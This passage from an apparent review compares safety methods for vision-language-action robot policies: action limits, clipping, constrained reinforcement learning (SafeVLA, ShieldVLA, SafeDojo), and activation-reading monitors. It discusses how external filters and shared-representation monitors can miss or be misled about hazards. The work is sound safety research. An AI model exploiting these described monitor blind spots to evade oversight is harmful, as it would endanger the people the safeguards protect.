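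ActSafeGuard kept every step within the limits. The unconstrained π₀.₅ stayed within the position limits on only 51.4% of steps, and another policy, Fast-WAM, on 23.0%, even though all their training examples did so. These figures overstate how dangerous the policies were, because the researchers took most of the limits from the largest and smallest joint positions in the demonstrations. A joint slightly outside that range may still be safe.

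Clipping the finished plan kept every step within the limits, as ActSafeGuard did. ActSafeGuard had a higher task success rate, averaging 80.25% for π₀.₅ under position limits, compared with 77.25% for clipping. Neither method prevents the arm from hitting a cup within its permitted range.

### Training with a cost limit

SafeVLA, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, is meant to make the policy itself safer. As Ma and colleagues describe it, SafeVLA uses reinforcement learning to maximise reward subject to a constraint on safety costs. The standard way to do this is to maximise

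expected reward − λ(expected cost − limit),

raising λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowering it otherwise. The policy needs no extra component after training, but the constraint applies only on average. If a bump costs 1 point and knocking over a pan of hot oil costs 10, a limit of 1 allows a bump in every run or a spilled pan in every tenth.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) criticises this approach because it can leave some violations or make the robot too cautious. It instead learns a value function from images, similar to Nakamura and colleagues'. The policy learns to pursue reward where this function indicates safety and to recover near unsafe states. Across five benchmarks, this reduced safety costs by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA and raised task success by 13 percentage points. The training labels come from a vision-language model that scores images against a written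 rubric. Tabbara and colleagues' results suggest that such labels could miss many failures, although they tested yes-or-no judgements, not rubric scores. *SafeDojo* (2026) instead predicts future safety costs with a video world model, so that training can account for later harm.

### What replaces interpretation

None of these methods requires an engineer to understand the policy, but each needs other information.

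| Method | What people have to provide |
|---|---|
| AEGIS | Depth cameras, a rule about what to avoid, and a model of how commands move the gripper |
| Latent safety filter | Recordings that include failures, with labels |
| Language-conditioned filter | A written constraint, and a way to detect violations during training |
| Action projection | A set of safe actions for each state, usually computed from the dynamics |
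| ActSafeGuard | Numerical limits on the robot's actions |
| SafeVLA | A cost for each kind of unsafe event |

Defenders of interpretability can reply that this information is often missing where a robot most needs it. Kim and colleagues, who favour external safeguards, accept that a filter for physical constraints cannot detect that handing someone a knife is dangerous in a particular situation. Collecting examples of the danger is also sometimes impossible. Nakamura and colleagues could spill 150 bags of sweets, but nobody could collect examples of a robot scalding a child in the same way.

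A policy's activations might help a safety mechanism recognise hazards, because a VLA has already learned about knives and stoves from images and text. Someone still has to provide the safety rules, such as not putting a soft toy on a stove. Wen and colleagues did this with harm scores for SAFE-Dict. A separate vision-language model can also recognise a stove, so reading the policy is worthwhile only if it is faster or more accurate.

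The other reply is that an outside filter receives the policy's proposed movements but not its goal. Suppose someone asks a robot for a cup that stands beside a bottle of bleach, and the policy reaches for the bleach. The two movements look almost the same at first, and a collision filter may never intervene, because gripping a bottle gently is physically safe. If the policy's activations reveal its target, as the attention head in KNOWS often did, a monitor could stop the arm before it picks up the bottle.

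The policy's goals matter much less when engineers can compute the safe set. A filter for the cart can ignore those goals because it only has to act while the cart can still stop. The goals matter more when the harm depends on what the robot will do with an object, or when no one can calculate the last moment to intervene safely.

The two approaches can also work together. Kim and colleagues suggest that safeguards could share internal representations with the robot's main model, which might make the safeguards faster and less cautious. Tabbara and colleagues' filter shows that safeguards can use a VLA's activations, though not yet reliably. However, with shared representations, an image that leads the policy to mistake bleach for a drink could mislead the filter in the same way. Kim and colleagues want safeguards outside the model so that its errors do not affect them.
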